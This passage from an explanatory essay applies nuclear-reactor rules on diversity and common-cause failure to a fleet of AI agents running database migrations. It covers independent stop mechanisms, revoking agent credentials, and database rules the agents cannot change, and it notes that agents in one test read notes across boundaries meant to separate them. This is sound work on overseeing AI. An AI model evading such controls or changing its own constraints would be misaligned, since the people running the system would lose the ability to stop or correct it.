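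Two computers with different designs can still fail together if they read data from the same memory and that memory fails. The guidance gives no formula for converting a degree of difference into a failure rate. The regulator's staff ask whether the parts are different enough, and separate enough, to avoid failing from the same defect.

An applicant can also rule out a failure by testing, if the system is simple enough. The tests have to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. A device with 20 on/off inputs has about a million input combinations, which would take about 17 minutes to test at 1,000 tests a second. Testing every sequence of two combinations, about 1.1 trillion in all, would take about 35 years at the same rate.

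The shop could test a small program that guards the database this way. A check that lets a migration run only when five yes/no conditions hold has just 32 possible inputs, and if it keeps no record of earlier requests, the order of requests does not matter. Nobody could test a language model this way, because its input can be almost any text.

The NRC demands less for less important equipment. A chiller that cools the control room matters less than the system that shuts down the reactor, because operators have other ways to control the temperature and time to use them. For such equipment, an applicant can base its case on the design, the quality of the development process and experience in service. But when two systems are connected, the staff assess both by the standard for the more important one. By the same principle, an agent that only drafts product descriptions would need as much scrutiny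 as one that changes the payments table if both could write to the same lesson store.

### What counts as a difference

Applicants need some way to describe how two safeguards differ. Preckshot's 1994 report for the NRC, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, distinguishes six kinds of diversity. The examples from the shop are only loose equivalents of these kinds.

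| Kind of diversity | In a reactor | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Different people design or maintain the safeguards | Different engineers write the rubrics for the writer and the reviewer |
| Design | The safeguards solve the same problem by different approaches | An agent checks some migrations and a fixed set of rules checks others |
| Software | Separate teams write different programs for the same goal | The agents run on different base models and harnesses |
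| Functional | The safeguards do different physical jobs that both help | One system checks migrations and another restores damaged tables |
| Signal | The safeguards respond to different measurements | One check reads test results and another counts completed payments |
| Equipment | The safeguards use sufficiently unlike hardware | Backups are on a different type of database server |

Preckshot was wary of differences that look larger than they are. Two manufacturers may use the same chips in their computers, or even sell the same circuit board under different labels. Some older systems used relays in two ways, so that one safeguard acted when it lost power and the other when it received power. This helped less than engineers expected, and in software the same difference can be a single instruction that reverses a yes or no. Giving two copies of an agent differently worded prompts may be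 similarly superficial, since varying the prompt hardly improved voting in Nogueira and colleagues' coding experiment.

He was also sceptical about separation by software. If only the operating system separates two programs on one computer, their independence depends on that system having no relevant fault. Even computers in separate rooms can disrupt each other over a network if one sends data the other cannot handle or fails to send data the other is waiting for. Margalit and colleagues found a similar problem when testing lesson stores, where agents could read notes across boundaries that the software was supposed to enforce.

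Preckshot's method helped engineers find a plant's vulnerabilities, but they had trouble showing that they had added enough diversity. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) reports that human diversity was typically the only kind power companies could use without much uncertainty about what the regulator would accept. Human diversity is a poor basis for confidence, because students at separate universities made the same mistakes in one experiment.

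The 2010 study therefore grouped acceptable combinations into three strategies, according to how much the technology differs. Strategy A pairs fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment. Strategy B pairs different digital technologies, such as a general-purpose microprocessor and a chip with logic circuits that engineers configure for the task. Strategy C pairs variations on one technology, such as two makes of microprocessor. Two language models from different vendors look most like Strategy C, while a language model paired with a short program with fixed rules is closer to Strategy B.

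The study also offers a method for scoring a system's diversity. In its current guidance, the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that an applicant should not rely on the score alone. A high score means that two systems differ in many listed respects, but some of those differences may not affect whether they fail together.

Operating experience has not yet settled how much credit diversity deserves. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) still describes common-cause failures and obtaining reliable failure rates as particular challenges for digital systems in nuclear plants. If regulators with decades of plant records find this difficult, a company should be suspicious of a precise diversity score for a fleet of AI agents that is a few months old.

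### Limits and discounts in other industries

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally does not accept a claim that common causes will defeat a redundant safety system less often than once in 100,000 demands. If two channels each failed once in 10,000 demands, multiplying their failure rates would give one joint failure in 100 million demands, a rate 1,000 times lower than that limit.

The civil aviation software standard DO-178C treats dissimilar versions as extra protection but warns that the amount of protection is usually impossible to measure. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 gives a method for estimating the beta factor. Engineers score a system for measures such as separation and diversity, and the score gives a β between 0.5% and 10% for a redundant pair. But the method covers hardware-related failures, so it cannot supply a β for two programs, let alone two agents.

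ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, gives the second kind of credit. It has four levels of rigour for safety requirements. A manufacturer can split a requirement at the highest level between two parts of the car and develop each part to a level two steps lower. The manufacturer must analyse dependent failures and show that the parts are sufficiently independent, which two copies of one program normally would not be.

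The shop could apply this kind of discount by testing the writer and the reviewer less because each has the other as a backup. It would then be relying on their independence twice, once to justify the reduced testing and again to catch the faults that the reduced testing missed.

### Backups that do a different job

Diversity across a whole plant usually goes beyond having two programs for the same calculation. Bishop gives shutdown rods, borated water and a concrete containment as examples. Rods and borated water slow the nuclear reaction by different means, while the containment keeps radioactive material in if the reaction has done damage. US rules require two independent systems for controlling the reaction, based on different principles, and at least one must use rods.

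Backups with different jobs can also protect against a mistake in a specification. A reactor's containment does not carry out the shutdown calculation, so it still helps if the specification for that calculation is wrong. But the separation is rarely complete. Preckshot describes four layers of protection: the normal control system, the reactor shutdown system, emergency equipment such as cooling, and the operators with their instruments. All four depend on sensors, so one bad sensor could give several layers wrong readings at once.

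Airbus flight controls, which Bishop lists among working systems that use diverse software, combine several of these ideas. On the A320, two computers of one type control the ailerons and elevators. Three of another type control the spoilers and can also take over the elevators. The two types came from different manufacturers and use different processors. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel that run different software, and it disconnects itself if the channels disagree. Pilots can also control the rudder and tailplane trim mechanically.

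The two channels do not need to determine which of them is right, because another computer can take over. Bishop calculates that if each program independently has a 90% chance of containing no faults, there is a 1% chance that both programs in such a fail-safe pair are faulty, compared with a 2.8% chance that at least two are faulty in a voting trio. The pair is safer only if stopping is safe, as it is for one computer among five or for a migration that can wait.

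The shop could add a safeguard that does a different job by monitoring completed payments and automatically restoring the old table when they stop. It would not need to analyze migrations, so it would work even if every agent and the evaluator agreed that a one-step rename was correct. It would also provide signal diversity, because it counts payments instead of reading test results. However, it would act only after the failure, so a few customers would be unable to pay before then.

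### When a backup adds faults

Requiring diversity can make a system worse. In a 1994 memorandum from the NRC, Commissioner de Planque warned that designing for certain valve failures could make a plant less reliable overall because the design would be more complex and could fail in new ways. The same reasoning applies to software diversity, which adds a second program and equipment to compare it with the first.

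A backup can also act when it should not. The NRC requires applicants to analyse such false activations along with failures to act. It points out that operators may take longer to diagnose and correct an emergency cooling system that starts only partly, while the instruments show success, than one that does not start. Suppose two reviewers at the shop each wrongly reject 2% of sound migrations. If either can block a migration, together they will reject nearly 4%, and engineers who see many false alarms may start to override the reviewers.

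Separate specifications have a similar drawback. They could prevent two teams from copying the same mistake, but Bishop warns that the specifications may not be equivalent. The programs would then disagree even when each followed its own specification correctly. He thought that in practice engineers would use one good specification unless they could prove mathematically that two were equivalent.

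The money might also do more good if spent on other defences. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, describes diversity as one defence among several, alongside others such as development practices that prevent and remove errors and designs that limit the kinds of failure that can occur. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* likewise treats avoiding faults as the first protection. Both arguments support the NRC's 2023 decision to let applicants make their case with other measures, though neither shows that diversity is useless.

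The objection about complexity is weaker when the backup is much simpler than the system it protects. A rule that stops agents from deleting a table introduces far fewer new faults than a second language model does. Even simple devices need testing. The NRC suggests a watchdog timer as a possible alternative to diversity. The timer puts equipment into a safe state when software stops responding, but Preckshot notes that such timers have proved hard to implement reliably.

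### What a reviewer would ask about a fleet

Suppose the shop claims that its fleet is diverse because half of its 1,000 agents run on a second base model. A reviewer trained on nuclear safety rules would have some useful questions about that claim, even though those rules don't apply to online shops and a failed payment is less serious than a reactor accident.

A reviewer would ask which failure the second model is supposed to prevent. If it is a bad update from the first vendor, the claim of diversity is reasonable. If it is a wrong note, the reviewer would ask whether both halves of the fleet read the same lesson store. The NRC's rule against shared memory concerns computer hardware, but the reason for it applies equally well here, because one corrupted resource could mislead both halves. Given the ban on shared engineering tools, the reviewer would have the same concern about a shared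 evaluator, test suite or process for writing lessons.

The reviewer would then want evidence that the two models are unlikely to fail together. Even if the models came from different vendors, the shop would have to show how often both fail on the same realistic migrations, including renames while the site is running, and repeat the measurement after each major update.

If the shop withdraws either model because of a serious fault, the other model's 500 agents will have to do the work of 1,000. The shop could plan to postpone everything except urgent jobs, but it should find out beforehand whether each model can handle those, because a model that has done only routine work may not be able to.

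The shop would also need a manual way to stop the agents that does not depend on them or their harness. A stop button that sends its command through the harness may not work if the harness has failed. Revoking the agents' database passwords would be more independent. The reviewer would ask how quickly someone could do this and how that person would learn of a problem the evaluator had missed.

The NRC's main question for the shop would be what happens if every agent follows the wrong migration note, and the shop could answer it without estimating β. With no other safeguard, customers cannot pay until engineers repair the tables. If the database rejects attempts to rename any column that the running site has used in the past day, the migrations fail and the site stays up. This protection works even if both base models are wrong about the note, as long as the agents don't have permission to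 change the rule.
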